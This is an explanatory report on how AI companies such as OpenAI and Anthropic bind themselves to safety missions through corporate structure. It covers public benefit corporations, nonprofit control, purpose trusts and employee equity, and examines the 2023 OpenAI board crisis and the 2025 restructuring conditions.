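# Safety missions and commercial incentives in AI companies: governance, employee shares and hiring

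## How a company can be bound to a mission, and how its staff are paid in shares

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems say they exist to make the technology safe, or good for humanity, and not merely to earn money. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both written such a purpose into their legal documents. A company's mission is a purpose of this kind that it has put in its charter or otherwise publicly promised. Both companies have also sold shares to investors who want a return, and they pay their staff partly in shares.

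A company's safety mission and its commercial interests often agree, since a model that deceives its users is also a bad product. But they can conflict, for example when engineers find a worrying fault in a new model a month before launch and the company must decide whether to delay while a rival releases its own. The outcome then depends on who has the legal power to insist on a delay, how much the people deciding would lose by it, and how much they are willing to lose.

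### What directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, as are most large American companies. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care (they must inform themselves before deciding) and a duty of loyalty (they must not put their own interests first). Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

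A dispute over craigslist, the classified-advertising website, shows the limits on putting a mission ahead of shareholders in a for-profit company. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, held most of the votes and wanted the site to stay largely free to use permanently. eBay owned a minority stake. To stop eBay from taking over after their deaths and starting to charge, the two men adopted a "rights plan", which makes it ruinously expensive for an outsider to build up a large holding. In 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, refused to accept this as a valid purpose. The judge admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but held that because they had chosen a for-profit company and taken millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for its shareholders.

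The same judgment leaves directors free to raise wages, give to charity or protect a company's culture, as long as they can rationally connect the spending to eventual shareholder value. The board of an ordinary AI company could therefore hold back a dangerous model and defend the delay as protection against lawsuits and lost customers. But it would be in legal trouble if it said openly that the delay would cost shareholders money they would never recover.

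Since 1 August 2013, a for-profit company in Delaware has been able to become a public benefit corporation, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an open casebook for law students. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, such a company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The statute sets no weights for these three interests, so a board may comply with it even if it puts safety first in one decision and revenue first in the next.

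The law gives directors generous protection. A director who makes an informed decision without a personal stake in it has met the duty to balance, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a personal stake unless it would in an ordinary company. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says it does. A Delaware charter can therefore free that director from paying damages for the failure, since it can do so for carelessness but not for bad faith or disloyalty.

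Hardly anyone can sue a board over how it balances shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue to enforce it. Only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares can do so. Ordinary corporations have no such minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to H2O. For a company on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, and for today's AI companies $2 million is far less. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its last large private funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Shareholders would need roughly $19 billion worth of shares to reach 2% at that value, but only $2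 million worth once the company is listed.

With a lower bar to suing, shareholders can complain that a board neglected the mission, but they can just as easily complain that it spent too much on it. The board must also report to shareholders at least every two years on how far it has promoted the public benefit, but it chooses the standards itself and need not show the report to anyone else. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports very little public litigation over how directors handle a company's purpose. Scholars cited in the chapter call the public benefit corporation nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most directors who consider the interests of people other than shareholders.

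The named benefit can also change. Willison (2026), a programmer, found that the 2021 version of Anthropic's charter referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", wording that the company later replaced. The current version refers to humanity's long-term benefit, which is hardly a weaker commitment. But the subchapter on public benefit corporations sets no special majority for rewording or dropping a benefit, so the ordinary rules for amending a charter apply. The form allows directors to favour the mission but does little to compel them, so founders have turned to other ways of binding them to it.

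### Nonprofit control, purpose trusts and share classes

Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the directors of a for-profit company. A charity has no shareholders, and its board owes its duties to the charitable purpose. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) describes how OpenAI arrived at this arrangement. Its founders set up a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations could not pay for frontier models (the most capable of their time), and they created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. The subsidiary's operating agreement placed the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. The public benefit corporation form provides no such ranking. Enforcement is the weak point, since typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue a charity's board for breach of duty. An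 attorney general has no financial stake in the share price, but Frazier doubts that these offices still have the resources or the political will to hold companies to account.

A purpose trust has a declared aim instead of a beneficiary. In an ordinary trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to a second (the trustee) to manage for the good of a third (the beneficiary), who can go to court if the trustee misbehaves. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), a purpose trust is valid even though no identifiable person benefits, and someone appointed by its terms may enforce it. If the trust holds shares with the right to elect directors, its trustees can choose a company's board without answering to an owner who wants a dividend. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is of this type. Whether such trustees are held to the trust's purpose depends on whom its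 terms appoint to enforce it. Anthropic's terms name the company itself and groups of large, long-standing shareholders. *Amoral Drift* points out that this is odd, because shareholders might sue trustees who damage the company but presumably not trustees who approve an unsafe and profitable plan.

Share classes can separate voting power from financial ownership. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and its founders own 10 million of them. With one vote per share, they have 10% of the votes. If their shares belong to a class with ten votes each, they have 100 million votes against everyone else's 90 million, so they control the company while owning a tenth of its value. A share can also carry votes without any claim on profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes a single share of this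 kind that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote. Using such shares to protect a mission requires everyone else to trust the founders, who keep their votes even if they lose interest in the mission.

Any of these devices may come with an override, a vote by which shareholders or others can change or end the body that protects the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think investors have good reason to want one. They argue that mission guardians whom investors cannot dismiss answer to nobody, and so may do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. The more common worry is that such guardians will do too little. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have tried guardians with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests, too few to support a general rule. Still, the trade-off they describe follows from the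 design, because an override that limits the damage bad guardians can do also weakens good ones.

### Employee shares, from grant to sale

Equity here means shares, or rights to shares or profits, that staff receive as pay. For example, a hypothetical engineer, Lena, joins a private AI company when its shares are worth $40 each. Her offer includes 10,000 restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later if she meets certain conditions. The units are worth $400,000 on paper.

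The main condition is that she stays at the company. Her units vest, or become hers, over four years, which is a common schedule. Nothing vests in the first twelve months, so if she leaves in month eleven she gets no shares. At the end of the first year 2,500 units vest, and another 625 vest every quarter after that. Many private companies also require a sale or stock market listing before a vested unit becomes an actual share, which spares staff a tax bill on shares they cannot yet sell.

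The company could have paid Lena in options instead. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the grant, here $40. If the shares rise to $100, each option is worth $60 and each restricted stock unit $100. If they fall to $30, the unit is still worth $30 and the option is worth nothing. Options therefore magnify price movements. If the price drops from $100 to $80, her units lose a fifth of their value, but the same number of options would lose a third. Exercising options also costs cash, and many companies give people who leave only about three months to do it.

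Profit participation units, a rarer form of equity pay, give staff a contractual claim on part of a company's future profits. Some cover only the value that builds up after the grant, so they work rather like options. OpenAI used them while its for-profit arm was a partnership and then a limited liability company, neither of which issues ordinary stock.

After three years, Lena has 7,500 vested units and no public market to sell them in. Her company arranges a tender offer, a sale in which investors buy from staff at a set price. The price is $100 a unit, and each employee may sell up to a fifth of their vested units. Lena sells 1,500 and receives $150,000 before tax. If the investors had withdrawn or the company had postponed the sale, she would have received nothing from her units that year. A tender offer gives staff money they can spend, for example on a house, and they know roughly when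 the next offer is due.

At the end of year four, all her remaining units have vested, and the company sells shares to the public for the first time (an IPO) at $120 each. Her 8,500 remaining shares are worth $1.02 million before tax, but she has signed a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a period after the IPO, traditionally about six months. If the price has dropped to $80 by the time the lock-up ends, her shares will be worth $680,000.

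Lock-ups often open in stages. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its directors (other than the founders), officers, and current and former staff and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Four further releases of 303 to 353 million shares each, open to other holders as well, were to follow between 15 December and 2 February, then about 1.7 billion shares after the annual results, and more over the following year. The shares opened at $111.50 on the Wednesday and closed at $88.30 on the Friday, so a holder who waited two days to sell received about a fifth less. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes a sharp fall in the chip maker's shares in the six months after its flotation, which cost employees who had kept theirs.

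### Why a delay costs the people who decide on it

Developing frontier AI takes more money than any founder or donor has available. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, puts the total raised at $141 billion and the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Investors are paying for growth that has not happened yet. A company that holds back a model for six months earns its revenue later and may permanently lose customers to a rival, and its share price can fall as soon as investors hear of the delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the company's public benefit status, a legal commitment to its mission, might also lead some investors to value the stock at a discount.

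Suppose Lena is in the meeting where her company decides whether to postpone its next model just before the flotation. If it does, and investors mark the shares down by a tenth, she loses about $102,000. Executives lose far more because they hold far more shares. These incentives can affect the decision even if everyone means well, because the evidence of danger is usually ambiguous and everyone weighing it would lose money if they concluded that the model should be delayed.

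The chapter *Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argued that companies on the stock market shed their social commitments over time because boards fear takeovers and believe they must maximise profit. Founders have responded by taking power away from shareholders. But the chapter argues that AI companies also depend on scarce researchers and big technology partners who hold stakes in future profits. It calls them "superstakeholders" and expects them to push towards profit however well the board is protected from shareholders. Its main evidence is one event at OpenAI in November 2023. The incentive it describes applies to AI companies generally, but people who joined them for the mission may sometimes push the other way.

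The companies reply that earning money serves the mission. Researchers can only study the dangers of the strongest models if they have such models, and revenue pays for both the models and the research. A leading company can set practices that customers come to expect of its rivals, and legislators listen to it when they write rules. If it drops out, the others carry on without it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman give the strictest version of the founders' view, that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialisation. The three were Anthropic's outside counsel, so they were presenting their client's case. Fried and Reiter, who have no such tie, agree with part of this argument. They write that if only one or two companies restrain themselves, unrestrained ones will rush to take the profitable opportunities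 left behind.

The argument has no obvious stopping point. Every delay weakens the position that is supposed to give a company its influence, so the same reasoning can justify every release, and each company that follows it gives the others a reason to hurry. A mission of this kind also doesn't have to involve winning. In 2019 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's "goal isn't to be the ones to build it" but to see that it went well for the world, and OpenAI repeated in May 2023 that it need not be first.

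The reply is also a much stronger argument against one company slowing down alone than against several slowing down together, since in that case none of them loses its place. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making this distinction. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but most other measures to slow development would have to apply across the industry. A company that sincerely holds this view should be working for a coordinated slowdown, and should be able to name some danger that would make it stop alone.

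## OpenAI in November 2023: a nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive and the staff bring him back

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with them. Dismissing him was the strongest power that OpenAI's structure gave them. By late the following Tuesday he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

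### A charity in control, and a cap on returns

Under the structure OpenAI (2019) announced that March, the nonprofit's board controlled the new for-profit partnership. The cap on returns applied to employees as well as investors, and anything above it went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

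The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invests $10 million reaches the cap at $1 billion. If the stake would pay $600 million without a cap, the investor keeps all of it and the charity gets nothing. If it would pay $5 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the charity gets $4 billion. With a cap of five times, the investor would keep $50 million in both cases, and the charity would get $550 million in the first and $4.95 billion in the second.

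Later investors had lower caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public statements, notes that OpenAI negotiated each cap with the investor and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI did not confirm this, and in 2025 it removed the caps.

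*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) cites a newspaper's complaint that the cap was "so high that it might as well not exist". The complaint is fair for a cap of 100 times the investment, but less so for a cap of five times. But any such cap mainly determines how very large profits are divided. An investor still far below the cap gains from every extra dollar of profit, as in an ordinary company, and has the same reason to dislike a delay. The same is true of employees, but OpenAI's announcement gave no figure for their caps, so it is hard to say how far below them they were in 2023.

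### Five days in November

By then OpenAI had about 770 employees, and Microsoft was its largest investor and supplied its computing power. The nonprofit's board was down to six people, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors without equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre.

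On Friday these four dismissed Altman. The board said in the announcement by OpenAI (2023) that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this hindered its work, and that it had lost confidence in him. It gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and it removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that someone on the board should have called him first and that the affair was "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

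Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would fall apart without Altman. Murati pressed for his return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

At 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, The Information reported that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft. Six and a half hours later it reported that OpenAI's staff were threatening to quit. In a letter to the board, they called it "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead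 independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces these demands. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed the letter.

About 500 employees had signed the letter when it became public. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the number above 700 by Monday afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and the three independent directors were still refusing to resign.

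The board agreed on Tuesday to bring Altman back. While negotiating his return that day, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask their views on possible new directors, according to court filings that GeekWire reported. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. The new directors were Bret Taylor, whom the staff had suggested in their letter, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal. The summary of its findings, as quoted in Fortune (2024), attributed the events to "a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Mr. Altman".

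### The share sale that was weeks away

The dismissal came when OpenAI's staff had a lot of money at stake. In October, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) had reported negotiations over a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, up from about $28 billion in April, according to HRKatha, a human-resources news site. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which was due to close in December.

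A stake worth $1 million at the April valuation would be worth about $3.1 million at the proposed sale price. If the sale had failed and the price had returned to April's level, its holder would have lost $2.1 million on paper and received no cash. Profit participation units that covered only growth since April would have been worth nothing at that price. If the company had collapsed, all units would have been worthless.

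The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, that is $1.3 million each. The true average must have been lower because former employees and earlier investors could sell too. Senior employees also held much more than junior ones. Still, for many employees this was probably the most money they had ever been close to receiving.

When most of the staff signed the letter on Monday, they had good reason to think that the money they expected from the share sale depended on getting Altman back. The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell expected no sale, or one at a lower price. An update that night said the sale appeared safe because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back, but on Sunday the board hired Shear instead.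 After Altman's return, The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* described the sale as "back on track", and staff later got an extra month to decide whether to take part.

### Why almost everyone signed

This doesn't prove that they signed for the money. Two of the signatories have since testified that they were afraid the company would fall apart. They were witnesses in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company and lost at trial in May 2026.

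One signer, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that without Altman she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026). Another signer, Sutskever, said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. They were only two of 747 signers, they were recalling their motives two and a half years later, and both gave reasons that reflect well on them. Campbell's account still deserves some weight, because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness against OpenAI and she had no obvious reason to make the letter look good. If she is right about her motives, concern for OpenAI's mission led her to sign a letter against the board legally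 responsible for it.

Employees' fear for the company is hard to separate from fear for their shares, since a collapse would have destroyed both. The letter's threat to move to Microsoft does not rule out money as the motive. If all 747 signatories had left, they would have wiped out the value of the units they were hoping to sell, but they had written only that they "may" resign, and they risked little by signing. Someone who cared only about the share sale could reasonably have signed in the hope that the board would give in before anyone had to leave.

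Of the four directors, the three with no equity held out, while Sutskever, who had some, changed sides. This split fits the explanation that money influenced their choices, but Sutskever is only one person, and he had many other ties to the company that the independent directors lacked. In October 2025 he testified that he had not worried about losing his equity. His lawyer would not let him say what it was worth.

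The sale gave the staff a strong motive to sign, but a staff with nothing to sell might have signed as well, so the case doesn't show that share wealth caused the outcome. It would help to know whether employees with little to sell signed less often than those with millions at stake, but only 23 people didn't sign, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Some of the signatories were certainly loyal to Altman. Brockman and the three researchers quit on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and with the share sale only weeks away. For the other signatories, signing the letter is weaker evidence of loyalty, because people could evidently distrust Altman and still want him back. Murati signed, and she later testified that Altman was given to "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology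 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever also signed, although he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year and had sent the independent directors a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

Most of the staff knew nothing about the memo. They had only the board's statement that Altman had not been candid, and they complained in their letter that the board had given no evidence, as Fortune (2023) reported. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and even Shear, whom the board had just chosen, was asking for proof. People with very different interests made the same complaint, which suggests that the board's silence did damage regardless of how the staff felt about their shares.

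The directors had reasons for dismissing Altman. At the trial, Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that Sutskever had sent dozens of pages of examples. In one case, she said, Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip an internal safety review. Altman denies being dishonest. A pattern of many small incidents is hard to explain in a press release, and the board also had a problem with its sources. Sutskever said under oath that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. Within two days of the dismissal, Murati, the board's main source, was campaigning to reverse it.

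Sutskever also said he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. If the other directors thought the same, they would have seen little need to prepare an explanation for the staff. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

There is some evidence that people put pressure on the staff. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A reporter for Fortune (2023) understood that one of OpenAI's venture-capital investors had helped to draft the letter. The investors had an obvious motive, since they could have lost their entire investment. But the first claim is hearsay, and the second rests on one reporter's unnamed sources. The rapid growth in signatures doesn't show whether employees felt pressured, because a popular letter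 would spread through a company of 770 people just as quickly as one they felt pushed to sign.

Employees could also have felt pressure to sign even if no colleague urged them to. Suppose that on Monday morning an engineer at OpenAI thinks the board was probably right, but five hundred colleagues have already said that they may leave. If they do, she will be working at a company with too few people to build anything, and her units will be worthless whether she signed or not. If they stay because Altman returns, she may prefer not to be one of the few who opposed him. So she signs, and the next person to hesitate sees 501 names. A letter like this can reach 97% even if only the first few hundred signatories feel strongly about it. The 747 signatures are therefore a poor measure of how many employees thought the board was wrong.

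### Why the directors gave way

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could outvote them. All the protections from financial pressure that OpenAI had designed for them in 2019 were in place. But the directors could not make employees stay. An AI company's value depends heavily on people who know how to build and run its models. If nearly all of them leave together, the board still controls the company's name, some contracts and the models, but has few people to operate those models.

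Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat of mass resignation much stronger, and it also protected Microsoft's investment. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had the money and the computers, and after years of partnership it could keep using much of OpenAI's technology. Nadella testified that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its position in the AI under development. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said. He also said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk.

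Without Microsoft, the threat would have been weaker but still credible. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, had said publicly that he was ready to back whatever Altman did next. But a new company would have needed months to obtain computing power and could not have promised 770 people jobs overnight. The board might then have had time to explain itself, and some staff might have reconsidered.

The directors could also have refused to resign and let the staff leave. Toner seems to have been prepared for this. According to the staff's letter, the board had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories quoted this as proof that the board was unfit. Yet every employee had accepted something similar in the 2019 agreements, which was that they might lose their whole stake for the sake of the mission. Such an agreement prevents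 employees from suing over the loss, but they can still resign to try to avert it.

Destroying OpenAI, the directors' last resort, might not have served the mission. If most of the staff had rebuilt their work inside Microsoft, the same people would have been developing the same technology outside the charity's control, under a board that owed its duties to Microsoft's shareholders. Campbell sensibly feared this outcome.

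This episode does not show how a board would fare if it tried to delay a dangerous model. The directors dismissed Altman because they doubted his honesty and he resisted oversight, and they did not ask the staff to slow anything down. A board that could show the staff evidence of a specific danger might win more of their support, but it would also be asking them to accept a direct commercial loss, which the directors in 2023 never openly did.

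Campbell stayed at OpenAI for another year. She testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the safety experience of the people they had replaced. At the end of 2024 the company dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of highly capable AI, and she left.

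## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the conditions set by two attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own a minority of its shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed the change to raise enough capital. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, supervise charities and could have sued to stop the plan. In October 2025, they agreed not to object to a different plan, in which the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors.

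### How the first plan became the October deal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, soon after OpenAI's plans to restructure became known. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) also mentioned its talks with both offices, its own deliberation, and advice from civic leaders.

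Bonta was prepared to sue before OpenAI accepted his conditions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path*. Frazier's doubt that attorneys general still have the will to hold companies to account therefore seems too pessimistic for this stage of the restructuring. But the attorneys general had unusual leverage because OpenAI could not safely close the deal without them, and they have less now that it has closed.

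OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft got 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Altman reportedly took no shares. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns, so each owner's fraction of the profits now stays the same however large the profits become.

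The Foundation received a warrant in partial exchange for giving up the money above the caps. The warrant entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI sold no new shares, such a rise would make the company worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would receive.

### What the conditions require, and who can enforce them

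The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement with the nonprofit, and it ends only if both sides consent in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fines, and members of the public cannot sue under it because it applies only to the two parties. Delaware Attorney General Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments in a separate statement. Enforcement therefore depends on the two attorneys general and the nonprofit's own directors.

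On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On everything else, they can balance the mission against profit, like the directors of any public benefit corporation. For example, a director would break the rule by voting to release a model with a dangerous fault because a delay would hurt the share price. The nonprofit could then dismiss that director. If it did not, the attorneys general's clearest legal option would be to sue the nonprofit's directors, because the nonprofit signed the memorandum and the company did not.

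Such a breach would be hard to prove because it depends on why a director voted as they did. A director could also argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival take the lead, and the clause does not rule out that argument. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, expects OpenAI to exclude pricing, partnerships, release dates and the allocation of computing power.

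The mission's wording matters more under this rule because the mission is all the directors may consider. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that OpenAI's 2024 tax filing cut the mission to a single sentence about benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety. Jennings's office still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A court would probably have to settle any disagreement over whether the mission includes safety.

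The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend board meetings and must receive the information directors regularly get. If the company released a model against the committee's orders, or kept safety information from Kolter, it would be in breach. The memorandum requires a contract with the company that gives the committee its approval right, and the nonprofit could enforce that right. If the nonprofit did nothing, an attorney general could go to court.

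Even if the committee approved every model, an attorney general would have to show that its members had neglected their duty to the charity to establish a breach. The committee's full powers are set out in a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops models, but the strongest measure it names is halting a release. It doesn't say whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test.

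Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, through a special class of shares, and it can also remove them. A two-thirds shareholder vote can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee. With one vote per share and the stakes of October 2025, the other shareholders would have needed Microsoft's support to do this against the nonprofit's wishes, because they held 47% without Microsoft and 74% with it. Investors can therefore remove directors they find too cautious, but the nonprofit would choose the replacements.

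If anyone other than the nonprofit appointed a company director, the nonprofit could sue as the holder of the special shares. It can also give up those shares, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's board, so the board's membership matters. When the deal closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the other directors were supervising themselves.

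Under the memorandum, OpenAI had one year to add a second director who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. A missed deadline would be the easiest breach to prove. By September 2026, OpenAI had instead added two people to both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers (Not For Private Gain, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, is joining its board. His appointment meets the condition if he stays off the company's board.

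A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director the company employs. Not For Private Gain counts six of the nonprofit's ten directors, before Christiano joined, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer. He also sits on the safety committee, and is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023, according to Inside Philanthropy.

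The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in its special shareholder rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Consenting without complete notice would breach the memorandum. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal, but the memorandum does not let him veto it. If he objects, he has three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

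### Whether mission and profit now go together

OpenAI says the new structure removes much of the conflict between its mission and its business. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that it "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The more OpenAI earns, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more the Foundation can give away. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to making society more resilient to AI.

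This is true of the money for grants but not of a decision to delay a dangerous model. If a delay took a tenth off the share price, the Foundation would lose $13 billion at the October 2025 valuation, and its directors would have to ignore that loss when they judged the danger. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant makes this worse, since the Foundation gets its extra shares only if the company grows very fast. The temptation isn't new, because the old nonprofit also stood to gain from enormous profits, but the Foundation now holds a large block of shares whose price can move on the day of a decision.

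The coalition considers the deal a substantial improvement on the first plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Under the first plan, the nonprofit would have had no more power than any other minority shareholder, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight. Under the 2019 structure, though, the mission outranked profit in every decision, including lobbying, whereas it now does so only on safety and security.

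OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI, and Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach AGI. OpenAI still promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But the coalition doubts that this promise is legally binding, because it is in OpenAI's published charter of principles and not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

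### How much money the charity gave up

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz puts the charity's loss at more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. He leaves the full calculation to others. His main figure for the old caps is columnist Matt Levine's estimate that investors could have received about $272 billion in total. Everything beyond that would have gone to the charity. The table below applies this estimate to three possible totals and ignores the warrant.

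| Total paid to all owners | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part at 26% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion | +$50 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion | −$98 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion | −$468 billion |

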